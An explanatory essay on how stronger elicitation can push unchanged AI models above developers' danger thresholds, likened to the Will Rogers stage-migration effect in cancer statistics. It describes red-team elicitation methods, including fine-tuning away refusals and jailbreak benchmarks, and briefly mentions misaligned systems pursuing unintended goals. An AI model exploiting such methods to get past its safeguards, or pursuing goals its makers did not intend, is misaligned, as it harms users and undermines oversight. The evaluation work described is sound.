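# The Will Rogers phenomenon and AI danger thresholds: what better testing does to counts of dangerous models

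## How is an AI model placed above or below a danger threshold?

Suppose a company tests in spring whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model fails the tasks. In autumn the company tests the unaltered model again, with better software around it and more computing time, and the model succeeds.

These cases matter because the leading AI developers tie their safety measures to tests like these, and governments have begun to write rules about them. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft or filters that block certain requests. A model's danger level is whether testers place it above or below the threshold. Better testing may account for part of any rise in the number of models above a threshold, but most readers will take the rise to mean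 that AI has become more dangerous. A similar problem arose in medicine when doctors changed how they sorted patients, and the resulting illusion is called the Will Rogers phenomenon. How far the comparison applies to AI depends on what developers measure when they place a model and what their thresholds apply to.

### Weights, models and systems

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards unless someone trains the network further. A model is unchanged if its weights are the same as before.

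Companies use the word "model" more loosely. In the glossary to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Two such versions can have different weights, so a difference between their scores may come from the weights rather than the testing.

Anyone who uses a model, including an attacker, uses it as part of a system: the model's weights together with prompts, tools, the software that runs it and a computing budget. The same weights can score very differently in different systems, because a language model computes the next piece of text from the text it has so far, and anything that changes that text changes the computation. For example, a model that gets a long multiplication wrong in one step may get it right if it first writes out the partial products, because each line it writes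 becomes input for the next. An error message from a program the model has just run also becomes input, and may help in the same way.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better elicitation would draw out. Testers cannot measure the whole gap, because its size depends on methods that they have not tried and that perhaps nobody has invented. They can only set a lower bound on it, by trying a better method and measuring how much the score rises.

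The easiest form of elicitation is a better prompt. A tester can state the task more clearly, add worked examples, or ask for the reasoning before the answer, known as chain-of-thought prompting. Testers can miss even simple steps. In an October 2024 review on its safety policy page, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, conceded that some of its danger tests had lacked chain-of-thought prompting or "best-of-N", the practice of taking many answers and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial shortfall to be low and said it had begun to track such gaps.

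Best-of-N is one example of the next form, a larger inference budget. The inference budget is the amount of computing, tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) or attempts that a model may use on a task. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, twenty attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Extra attempts also help an attacker only if the attacker can tell good answers from bad ones, which is easy when the task is to break into a computer but hard when it is to design a laboratory procedure.

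Tools and scaffolds take more work. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. Typically, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This may continue for hours, while the scaffold keeps notes that the model would otherwise lose access to. With a scaffold, a model can attempt a cyberattack rather than only describe one.

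The most laborious common form is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. Testers use it to make a model better at a particular kind of task, or to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which would otherwise hide some of its abilities. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is a borderline case of "no change in the model". Light fine-tuning arguably only uncovers an ability the model gained in its original training, while heavy fine-tuning may teach it something new, and there is no agreed line between the two. Developers' own danger tests are often borderline in the same way. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests a version that almost never refuses, which may have to be a separate variant of the model it intends to release.

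### From a threat model to a decision

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause great harm, how, and what stops them today. The developer then asks which abilities in an AI model would remove that obstacle. Google describes its "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to make one of these routes to harm possible. A model reaches Google's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in set scenarios, it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

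Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher level, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

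OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model opens a new route without ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, but it still used these thresholds for the model it released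 that September.

Developers then test the model, mostly with indirect measures, because they can't ask a novice to make a pathogen and see whether he succeeds. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information across five stages of making and releasing a biological weapon, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. It sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores that suggest a model may have crossed the actual danger threshold. Google similarly sets "alert thresholds" a little below the critical level to get a warning in time. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google finds that it is still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold.

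Company officials decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and no test score is decisive by itself. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results along with other evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic no longer names in advance the tests that will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, saying that the field moves too fast for such detail. The drawback of this flexibility is that an outsider who sees a model change level cannot always tell whether the scores, the tests or the officials' judgement changed.

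Developers also place models above a threshold without having shown that they belong there. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic expected that it might do this for a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

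OpenAI made both kinds of decision about Astra within a month. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the threshold. By then, in further testing, experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chain them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. Astra is not a clean example of the spring-and-autumn puzzle, because OpenAI also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably as it prepared the release, so its weights may have changed.

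A count of models above a threshold can therefore include both models that showed a dangerous ability and models whose developers could not rule it out. Stronger elicitation in testing can move a model above the threshold, while stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability may move it back below if its developer had placed it above out of caution.

### What the frameworks require of elicitation

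OpenAI is the most explicit, saying that its tests should approximate what the adversary in the threat model "could extract" from the model. The tests should use the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time, as well as fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. Because these techniques keep improving, OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It commits to watching for new techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed.

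Google tries to use suitable scaffolds and computing budgets in its tests, so that it assesses the "systems that will likely be produced with the model". It acknowledges that others may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers, and concludes that the tests must err on the side of caution. However, Google says it will do a full reassessment when a new version of a model has materially greater abilities. It does not give a better method of testing an old version as a reason for one, although it does monitor its models after release.

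Anthropic's requirements have become less specific. Under the 2025 policy, its researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results out of a model even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's, and had to consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The policy also called for a comprehensive new assessment of both new and existing models after six months' worth of improvements in elicitation. Anthropic counted in calendar time because it could not measure the improvements themselves, so even an unchanged model was due to be reassessed regularly. The 2026 policy instead provides for reassessment through Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must cover all its publicly deployed models, including old ones, give the results of capability evaluations for each, and discuss whether they have crossed the thresholds.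 But the policy sets no standard of elicitation for those evaluations, beyond committing the company to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, written for a California transparency law, with its own capability tiers.

Practice varies across the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that seven of twelve company policies dealt with elicitation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, partly establishes a common rule. Its safety and security chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what realistic misusers could achieve. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a further document explaining how its practices align with the Code and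 the Californian law.

### Shown, or there to be drawn out?

With a few exceptions, the thresholds concern what someone could get a model to do. OpenAI writes of what a model "can" do, Anthropic of systems "with the ability" to help, and Google of capabilities that a model must "possess". None of them defines a weapons or cyber threshold as a test score. The score is evidence of whether a model has crossed the threshold. The rules on elicitation make sense only if the score is treated this way, because a tester would have no reason to imitate a determined attacker, or to call the result a lower bound, if the threshold concerned only the test result.

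The exceptions are mostly in AI research. One of Google's levels applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates, so it depends on what has already happened. Google considers its own progress good evidence because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into this kind of research than it does. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, which might pursue goals their makers did not intend, depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much sensitive material it can access. A model could cross either threshold because a company had put it to more use, even if its weights and tests stayed the same.

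For the weapons and cyber thresholds, then, the model in the opening example may have been above the line in spring, when its testers placed it below. The autumn test would have corrected that mistake. But what "could be drawn out" of a model depends on the date. If attackers could already have built the autumn scaffold in spring, the spring verdict was wrong when the company gave it. If somebody invented the scaffold in July, the spring verdict may have been right about every system that anyone could then build, and the set of systems available to attackers changed over the summer.

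## What is the Will Rogers phenomenon, and how did it mislead medicine?

Doctors met a version of the spring-and-autumn puzzle when hospitals began using new kinds of imaging. The scans showed tumours that older equipment had missed, so doctors put some patients in a more serious category than they would have a decade earlier. Survival rates then rose in both the more serious category and the milder one. This would have happened even if the scans had not changed when any patient died.

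The Will Rogers phenomenon takes its name from a joke about the 1930s, when drought and unemployment drove many families from Oklahoma and nearby states to California. According to the joke, these "Okies" raised the average intelligence of both Oklahoma and California by moving. For that to be true, the migrants had to be less intelligent than the average Oklahoman but more intelligent than the average Californian.

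People usually credit the joke to Will Rogers, a humorist from Oklahoma, but the evidence is thin. Rogers died in August 1935, and Garson O'Toole (2021), who investigates the origins of quotations, found no match earlier than 1939. James Gregory's history *The Dust Bowl Migration* begins in the summer Rogers died, when an economist noticed more and more white families, many with licence plates from Oklahoma, Texas or Arkansas, looking for harvest work in California. O'Toole also found many similar sayings. Robert Muldoon, a prime minister of New Zealand, has been credited with one about New Zealanders who left for Australia.

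### Why both averages can rise

Suppose that a case with the value *x* leaves group A for group B. The case could be a family, a patient or an AI model, and the value could be anything that one can average. Group A starts with *a* cases and an average of *A*, so its values add up to *aA*. Once the case has left, the other *a* − 1 cases add up to *aA* − *x*, and their average is (*aA* − *x*)/(*a* − 1). Subtracting the old average, *A*, gives the change:

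change in A's average = (*A* − *x*)/(*a* − 1)

Group B starts with *b* cases and an average of *B*. The same steps give:

change in B's average = (*x* − *B*)/(*b* + 1)

When a case with value *x* moves from group A to group B, A's average rises if *x* is below it, and B's average rises if *x* is above it. The two averages therefore move in the same direction exactly when *x* lies between them. Both rise if A's average is the higher of the two, and both fall if B's is. The overall average stays the same because the cases and their values haven't changed.

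Stander and Stander (2010), in *A simple method for correcting for the Will Rogers phenomenon*, illustrate this with six imaginary birds on an island. The three in the north weigh 1, 2 and 3 units, and the three in the south weigh 4, 5 and 6, so the averages are 2 and 5. Then the bird that weighs 4 flies north. It is lighter than the southern average and heavier than the northern one, so both averages rise by 0.5, to 5.5 in the south and 2.5 in the north. No bird has gained weight, and the average of all six is still 3.5.

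Both regional averages can rise while the overall average stays the same because the lighter group now has four of the six birds instead of three. That group therefore counts for more in the overall average, which exactly cancels the two increases. The midpoint of the two regional averages ignores this change in group size, so it rises from 3.5 to 4.

Stander and Stander also point out that both averages can rise without any bird moving. If scientists first define a light bird as one below 3.5 units and later as one below 4.5, the bird that weighs 4 is reclassified from heavy to light, and both averages rise as before.

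If *k* cases with an average of *x* move from A to B at once, the averages of A and B change by *k*(*A* − *x*)/(*a* − *k*) and *k*(*x* − *B*)/(*b* + *k*), and the same condition applies to *x*. Survival rates need this version of the rule because a patient on any given date is either alive (100%) or dead (0%). A single patient therefore cannot fall between two ordinary survival rates, but the average for a group of patients can.

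### Lung cancer and the new scans

Doctors sort most cancers into stages. The usual system, TNM, is based on the tumour itself, any spread to nearby lymph nodes, and metastases, which are new tumours elsewhere in the body. Patients in a low stage tend to live longer, so researchers often compare survival stage by stage to see whether treatment has improved. If they compared all patients together, a hospital that saw more early cancers than in the previous decade would seem to have become better at treating them.

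In *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (1985), Alvan Feinstein, a doctor at Yale, and his colleagues Sosin and Wells showed how this precaution can fail. They compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The 1977 patients had higher six-month survival, both overall and in each of the three main TNM stages. This seemed to show that care had improved for patients at every stage.

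But the 1977 patients had also had many new imaging tests, some of which revealed "silent" metastases that doctors in the earlier period would not have found. Patients with silent metastases, who would previously have been placed in a "good" stage, were now placed in a "bad" one. Feinstein and colleagues named this stage migration. The patients who migrated did worse than the others in the good stage but better than the others in the bad stage, so moving them raised the average survival of both stages.

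But stage migration cannot explain the whole result, because it leaves overall survival unchanged and the 1977 patients also did better overall. Feinstein and colleagues identified a second effect, a "zero-time shift", which can raise the overall rate. Zero time is the moment from which researchers count survival, such as the first symptoms or the start of treatment. Suppose that a man will die of lung cancer in December whatever his doctors do. If he goes to hospital in August because he is coughing blood, he survives for four months and counts as dead at the six-month mark. If a scan finds the cancer in April and treatment starts then, he survives for eight months and counts as alive. The earlier scan raises the six-month survival rate without extending his life. Researchers now usually call this lead-time bias, as the US National Cancer Institute does in its guide to screening statistics.

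Feinstein and colleagues then sorted the patients by symptoms, such as coughing blood on arrival, which a scan could not change even if it moved a patient to a different TNM stage. When they compared patients with similar symptoms, survival in 1977 was similar to survival in the earlier period, so most of the apparent progress in these patients disappeared. The study covered only one type of cancer and six months of follow-up, so it did not prove that cancer treatment in general had not improved.

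On the day the study came out, *The Nation* (1985), a news column in the Los Angeles Times, warned that better survival figures might be "statistical mirages". It explained the zero-time shift, in which doctors were spotting the disease sooner and so following patients for longer before they died, but left out the less intuitive half of the finding.

Feinstein's group later isolated stage migration by staging the same lung cancer patients twice, first with the older kinds of diagnostic data and then with all the newer data. Because the patients were the same, measuring survival from an earlier date could not explain any difference. Testa, Nahum and colleagues (1999) report in *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading* that about 15% of these patients moved from stages I and II into stage III. With the newer data, six-month survival was six percentage points higher in stage I, at 89%, and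 five points higher in stage III, at 44%. Stage II gained only one point, to reach 62%.

Under a more detailed version of the staging system, which split stage III, 25% of patients moved to a different stage, because more stages create more boundaries to cross. Median survival in stage I rose from 31.6 to 46.9 months, even though no patient lived longer.

### The same biopsies, read twice

In the lung cancer studies, doctors had learned something new about their patients. Prostate cancer is a cleaner example because the evidence stayed the same and only its interpretation changed.

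Pathologists give a prostate tumour a Gleason score from 2 to 10, higher for cancers they think are more likely to spread. In the mid-1980s they routinely gave scores of 2 to 5. Twenty years later such scores were rare, although the official scoring system had not changed in the previous decade, according to UConn Health Center's *Improvements in Prostate Cancer Survival Rates May Be Result of Classification Change* (2005). Over the same period, researchers reported better survival among men with a given score. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality noted in *Improved survival rate after prostate cancer treatment may reflect a statistical artifact* that many saw improved survival as evidence that PSA testing, which screens men's blood for signs of prostate cancer, was working.

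Peter Albertsen, a urologist at the Connecticut centre, and his colleagues tested this in *Prostate cancer and the Will Rogers phenomenon* (2005). From a state cancer registry they identified 1,858 men, aged 75 or under, diagnosed between 1990 and 1992, and they retrieved the original tissue slides. Between 2002 and 2004, an experienced pathologist who did not know the original scores regraded the slides by the standards of that time. About 55% of the slides got a higher score, and the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. Two other pathologists who graded samples of the slides also gave higher scores than the original readers had.

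Albertsen and colleagues then calculated the men's death rate from prostate cancer with each set of scores. The rate was 2.08 deaths per 100 person-years with the old scores and 1.50 with the new ones. (One hundred person-years is 100 men followed for one year, or 50 men for two.) The new scores made mortality look 28% lower, although the men and their dates of death were the same.

The same deaths can produce two rates because both figures are standardised for Gleason score. Researchers calculate the death rate at each score, then combine these rates in fixed proportions, as if both periods had the same mix of tumours. This normally makes a comparison fairer, but here it caused the error. When the bird flew north, both regional averages rose, but the overall average stayed at 3.5 because the number of birds in each region also changed. Weighting the two regions equally would have given 4.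 Regrading likewise made the death rates at given scores look better while it moved men into the higher and deadlier scores, and the standardised rates include only the first of these changes.

Albertsen suggested that the scores had drifted because pathologists had grown reluctant to give low scores to needle biopsies. A biopsy samples only part of a tumour, and the score often went up after a surgeon removed the prostate and a pathologist examined the whole tumour. In the UConn Health Center release, he worried that regrading was producing "a false sense of therapeutic accomplishment".

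### When a committee redraws the stages

Medical committees revise the definitions of the stages every few years, and each revision moves patients to a different stage even though their condition has not changed. Stander and Stander cite a breast cancer study in which Tan and colleagues compared the stages of 3,147 patients under the fifth and sixth editions of the American staging rules. The sixth edition moved 323 patients from stage II to stage III, and survival rose in both stages.

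The survival rates and group sizes imply that about 71% of these 323 patients lived for at least five years. As the rule requires, that is between the old rates for stage III (51%) and stage II (83%). Adding them to stage III would alone have raised its survival rate by 7.6 percentage points. The actual rise was 8.4 points, and the rest came from a small exchange of patients between stages III and IV.

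Woodward, Strom and colleagues (2003), in *Changes in the 2003 American Joint Committee on Cancer Staging*, found the same pattern over a longer period. They applied the 1988 and 2003 staging rules to 1,350 breast cancer patients treated with mastectomy and chemotherapy. Ten-year survival in stage II was 65% under the old rules and 76% under the new ones. In stage III it was 45% and 50%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

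The averages do not always rise together. Reid, Sanyaolu and colleagues (2011), in *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer*, studied 202 patients in South Wales who had surgery for cancer of the oesophagus, or gullet, between 1998 and 2010. The sixth edition of the TNM rules, TNM6, recorded only whether the cancer had reached any lymph nodes. The seventh, TNM7, also recorded how many nodes it had reached, and redrew the stages to match. When Reid and colleagues restaged the same patients under TNM7, 11.9% changed stage, with 20 moving down from stage II to I and four moving up from stage II to III.

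| Five-year survival | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Breast cancer, fifth to sixth edition (Stander and Stander)** | | |
| Stage I | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Stage II | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| Stage III | 50.6% | 59.0% |
| Stage IV | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| **Oesophageal cancer, TNM6 to TNM7 (Reid and colleagues)** | | |
| Stage I | 78.3% | 62.2% |
| Stage II | 46.3% | 50.7% |
| Stage III | 18.3% | 17.6% |
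| Stage IV | 0% | 0% |

Five-year survival in oesophageal cancer appeared to fall sharply in stage I and improve in stage II. By the same kind of rough calculation, about 44% of the 20 patients who moved down from stage II to stage I lived for five years. That was far below the old average for stage I and slightly below the old average for stage II, so their move lowered the first and raised the second. Few if any of the four patients who moved up to stage III can have lived for five years, so their move also raised the stage II rate and slightly lowered the stage III rate. Across all 202 patients, five-year survival works out at about 36% under both sets of rules.

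Some revisions move far more people. The eighth edition of the American staging rules for breast cancer added tumour biology, such as whether the cancer responds to hormones. In *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race*, Nittala, Mundra and colleagues (2021) applied the new rules to 300 women treated at a hospital in Mississippi, and 62% changed stage. Survival rose in some stages and fell in others, and the pattern differed between Black and white patients. Some of these groups were very small, so the individual figures mean little, but a reader could not have told from the survival rates alone which way the patients had moved.

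### Better staging and bad comparisons

In many of these cases the newer method was better. A doctor who knows about a patient's silent metastases can give a more accurate prognosis. Reid and colleagues concluded that TNM7 predicted survival better than TNM6. When they put the old and new classifications into one statistical model, only the new edition's "prognostic groups", which also account for how abnormal the tumour cells look, independently predicted how long patients would live. The mistake was to compare stage II survival rates across editions as though "stage II" still meant the same group of people. Reid and colleagues therefore wanted clinical trials to state which edition they had used.

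A newer method is not always more accurate, though. Albertsen thought that pathologists might now be labelling many low-grade tumours as more dangerous than they were. This differs from overdiagnosis, in which a test finds a real cancer that would never have caused harm. British pathologists doubted the evidence for later changes to bowel cancer staging, and in 2011 they were still using the fifth edition of the TNM rules, more than a decade after it came out.

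The same error can arise between hospitals or countries in a single year, if some look harder for metastases than others. According to Testa and colleagues, it can even arise in a randomised trial when the treatment helps to determine the stage. For example, a pathologist who examines a lung tumour and nearby lymph nodes after surgery can stage the cancer more accurately than a doctor who has only a scan. If a trial compares surgery with another treatment, the surgical patients' survival will therefore look better at each stage even if the operation did them no good. In one large set of lung cancer figures, five-year survival in stage IB was 38% for patients staged before surgery and 57% for patients staged from tissue removed in surgery. Part of that gap may have arisen because patients fit enough for surgery tend to live longer anyway.

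Stage migration also complicates a current argument about lung cancer surgery, which Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues (2026) review in *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* In a study of 16,800 patients whose lymph nodes seemed free of cancer, those who had more nodes examined lived longer, up to about 11 to 16 nodes. The researchers favoured stage migration as the explanation, rather than a benefit from removing more nodes. A pathologist who examines only a few nodes will miss some cancers that have spread, and the patients who have them lower the average survival of the group that seems free of spread. Such findings nevertheless helped make ten nodes a quality standard for American hospitals. A later analysis of 102,225 operations found no further gain beyond about four or five nodes, and the accrediting body has since replaced the count with a rule about which parts of the chest the nodes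 must come from.

Better staging can also lead to real gains, because doctors use the stage to choose a treatment. If no effective treatment exists for the spread that a new test reveals, the patient gets only a more accurate label. But Testa and colleagues pointed to colon cancer and germ cell tumours (which arise from the cells that produce sperm and eggs) as cases where more sensitive tests were paired with effective radiotherapy or chemotherapy. Those patients lived longer, so the improvement in the statistics was real.

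## What happens to counts and averages when a model is moved up a level?

The medical studies concerned average survival within each stage. In AI, the more obvious figure to report is a count, such as the number of models above a danger threshold. Moving a model up a level always raises this count by one. The effect on each level's average depends on which model moves, and only the averages can show the Will Rogers phenomenon. Nobody seems to have applied the phenomenon by name to AI thresholds, so the argument here extends the medical one and relies mostly on invented models.

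### Eight invented models

Suppose eight models each have a harm index, a fixed number for the damage the model is likely to enable in a year. Testers cannot observe the index, so they classify the models by testing their abilities. Five models, with indexes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, are below the threshold, and three, with indexes of 70, 80 and 90, are above it. The testers then build a better scaffold and retest all eight, and the model with an index of 50 crosses the threshold.

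| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | 3 | 4 |
| Average harm index below the threshold | 30 | 25 |
| Average harm index above the threshold | 80 | 72.5 |
| Average harm index of all eight | 48.75 | 48.75 |

No model has changed. Both averages fell because the moved model's index of 50 lay between them. Readers may think that AI has become more dangerous if they see only the count, or that both groups of models have become safer if they see only the averages.

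Both averages rose in the lung cancer studies because the researchers measured survival, where higher is better. If they had reported death rates, both averages would have fallen, as the harm index does here.

The fall in the lower average is partly real, because the four models still below the threshold are less harmful, on average, than the five that were there before. A company that picks one of them at random therefore runs a smaller risk. But it would be a mistake to read the fall as a trend in the models themselves. A summary index that gave the two levels equal weight could invite the same mistake, because it would drop from 55 to 48.75, much as the death rate from prostate cancer seemed to drop when researchers standardised it for Gleason score.

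These effects reverse when a model moves down, as might happen if its developer had placed it above the threshold out of caution. If the model with an index of 50 returned to the lower level, the count would fall from four to three, and the averages would rise back to 30 and 80. There would seem to be fewer dangerous models, but the models in each level would seem worse.

### Splitting a rise in the count

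A count is harder to interpret when new models arrive at the same time as a new test method. Suppose that last year testers found 4 of 20 models above a threshold. This year they use a better method on the same 20 models and on 10 new ones. They find 7 of the old models and 6 of the new ones above the threshold, so the count rises from 4 to 13.

Three of the nine extra models are old ones that have not changed. Progress in AI may not account for all of the other six, because the old method might have missed some of them. Suppose it would have put only four of the ten new models above the threshold. With the old method in both years, the count would then have risen from 4 to 8.

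| Models above the threshold | 20 old models | 10 new models | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| New method | 7 | 6 | 13 |

If the old method is the base for comparison, new models account for four of the nine extra crossings and the change of method for five. If the new method is the base, last year's figure should have been 7, so new models account for six, the rise from 7 to 13, and the change of method for three. The two answers differ because two of the new models cross the threshold only under the new method. Adding them to the count took both their release and the improved test. An analyst can divide these two evenly between the causes, which gives five for new models and four for the change of method, but this split is only a convention.

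The better method for comparing counts depends on the question. If the new method comes closer to what an attacker could do, the rise from 7 to 13 is the better estimate of how much the number of dangerous models has grown. But if testers can no longer run some of the older models, the old method may be the only way to compare with earlier years.

Even a like-for-like rise in the count does not mean that the typical model has become more dangerous, because more models were tested. Under the old method, 20% of last year's models crossed the threshold. At that rate, two of the ten new models would have crossed, but four did. Half of the like-for-like rise from 4 to 8 therefore comes from testing more models. The share of models above the threshold rose from 20% to 27% under the old method, and from 35% to 43% under the new one. A report that compared last year's published share with this year's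 would show a jump from 20% to 43%.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with autism, because diagnoses rose steeply while doctors were changing how they diagnosed it. King and Bearman reviewed the records of 7,003 people enrolled with California's developmental services department. As *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion* recounts, they attributed 26.4% of the rise in autism cases between 1992 and 2005 to diagnostic change, meaning that a person who already had another diagnosis, such as intellectual disability, received one of autism in addition or instead. These people resemble the three reclassified old models. Such a figure leaves out children whose first diagnosis was autism but whom doctors would have missed under the older criteria. Those children correspond to the two disputed new models.

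Estimates for other places and periods are higher. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* reports that Hansen and colleagues attributed about 60% of the increase in Denmark to changes in reporting practices.

Researchers have also disagreed about which base to use. One study of Californian children born between 1990 and 2003 found a seven- to eightfold rise in autism. It estimated that changed criteria could have multiplied the number of cases by 2.2, the inclusion of milder cases by 1.56 and earlier diagnosis by 1.24, or about 4.2 times altogether. *A comparison of temporal trends in United States autism prevalence* disputes the factor of 2.2, which came from a Finnish comparison of the 1994 edition of the American diagnostic manual with the original definition of autism. Arguably, the 1994 edition should have been compared with the one doctors were using just before it.

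Even if the factor of 4.2 is agreed, the share of the rise that came from better counting depends on whether the changes in counting are applied before or after the other changes. In a rise from one case to eight, they account for 46% of the seven extra cases if they come first (from 1 to 4.2) and 87% if they come last (from 1.9 to 8).

Published AI assessments can change both their tests and the models they cover from one version to the next. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for several kinds of risk. No model was in a red zone, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For the next version, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added 17 more complex cyberattack scenarios, bringing the total to 32, and tested 13 models, including new releases. If the number of models in the yellow zone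 had changed between versions, readers could not have told from the totals alone whether the new tests or the new models were responsible. The direction of the change would also have been hard to predict, because harder tasks tend to lower scores while better elicitation raises them.

### How many models will a better test move?

A better test moves only the models that were already close to the threshold. A rule of thumb gives the approximate number:

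models moved ≈ number of models × density near the threshold × average score gain

The density is the share of all models per point on the score scale. Suppose 2% of 40 models lie in each of the five points just below the threshold, and better elicitation adds five points to every score. About 40 × 0.02 × 5 = 4 models will cross the threshold.

The rule works because a model crosses the threshold when it gains more points than it was short by. If every model gains five points, those less than five points below the threshold cross it. If the gains differ, the rule uses the average gain of the models near the threshold, since gains elsewhere don't affect the count. The rule becomes unreliable when the gains are large, because the density of models may vary over a wider stretch of the scale.

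Adding five points to every score has the same effect on the count as lowering the threshold by five points. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision software before hospitals use it, defines a "Threshold Flip Rate" as the share of patients whose classification changes when the threshold moves. The framework calculates this rate for 17 thresholds because a small shift may reclassify very few patients at some points on the scale and many at others.

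The spread of real AI scores is just as uneven. Concordia AI, which runs a risk-monitoring platform in China, tested models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. One benchmark scored resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak, which are tricks that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, 40% of models scored above 80. If their scores were evenly spread between 80 and 100, a tougher set of jailbreaks that took five points off every score would push about 10% of all models below 80. On a benchmark of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, so with the same even spread, a five-point drop would move only about 4% of all models below that line.

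A modest improvement in elicitation may make the count of dangerous models jump. If several companies release models of similar ability within a few months, their scores may cluster just below a threshold, and one better scaffold could push them all over it. The same scaffold may not change the count if the threshold lies in a gap between clusters.

### When the averages behave differently

The two averages do not always fall when a model moves up. In the example above, the harm index stayed fixed while the test results changed. If a report instead averages the test scores, better elicitation changes the values as well as the groups. Suppose the eight numbers are scores, the threshold is 60, and better elicitation adds ten points to each. The lower average rises from 30 to 35 and the upper from 80 to 82.5, so both levels look more dangerous. The overall average rises by ten points. If only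 the model at 50 gains ten points, the two averages fall to 25 and 75, even though the overall average rises slightly, to 50.

Stander and Stander give a similar example about income. A worker moves from a poorer economy to a richer one, and some people's incomes also change. Average income falls from about $23,700 to $22,500 in the poorer economy and from $45,000 to $43,000 in the richer one. Across all six people, however, it rises from about $34,300 to $36,200, so the two local averages are misleading.

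The averages also move in opposite directions if the harm index of the model that moves lies outside the range between them. Suppose the fifth model in the lower group had a harm index of 95 instead of 50, and earlier tests had badly underestimated it. When better elicitation moves it up, the lower average falls from 39 to 25 and the upper average rises from 80 to 83.75. The reverse can happen with a model that does well on tests but is of little use to a real attacker. If the model with an index of 20 moves up from the original group instead, the upper average falls from 80 to 65 and the lower average rises from 30 to 32.5. Both cases should be rarer the more closely test scores match real harm, because models near the threshold will then tend to have middling harm indexes.

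Some quantities that people might average have little to do with the tests. The number of reported incidents involving a model depends heavily on how many people use it, so a popular weak model may have more than an obscure strong one. Concordia AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. If safety scores are similar on both sides of a threshold, the two averages will be close together and few models will score between them.

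Developers may also protect their most capable models better, which would reverse the paradox. Suppose that attackers succeed, on average, in 10% of attempts against models below a threshold and in 2% of attempts against models above it. If a model against which they succeed 6% of the time moves up, both averages rise, because 6% lies between them. Both levels then look less secure, although no safeguard has become weaker.

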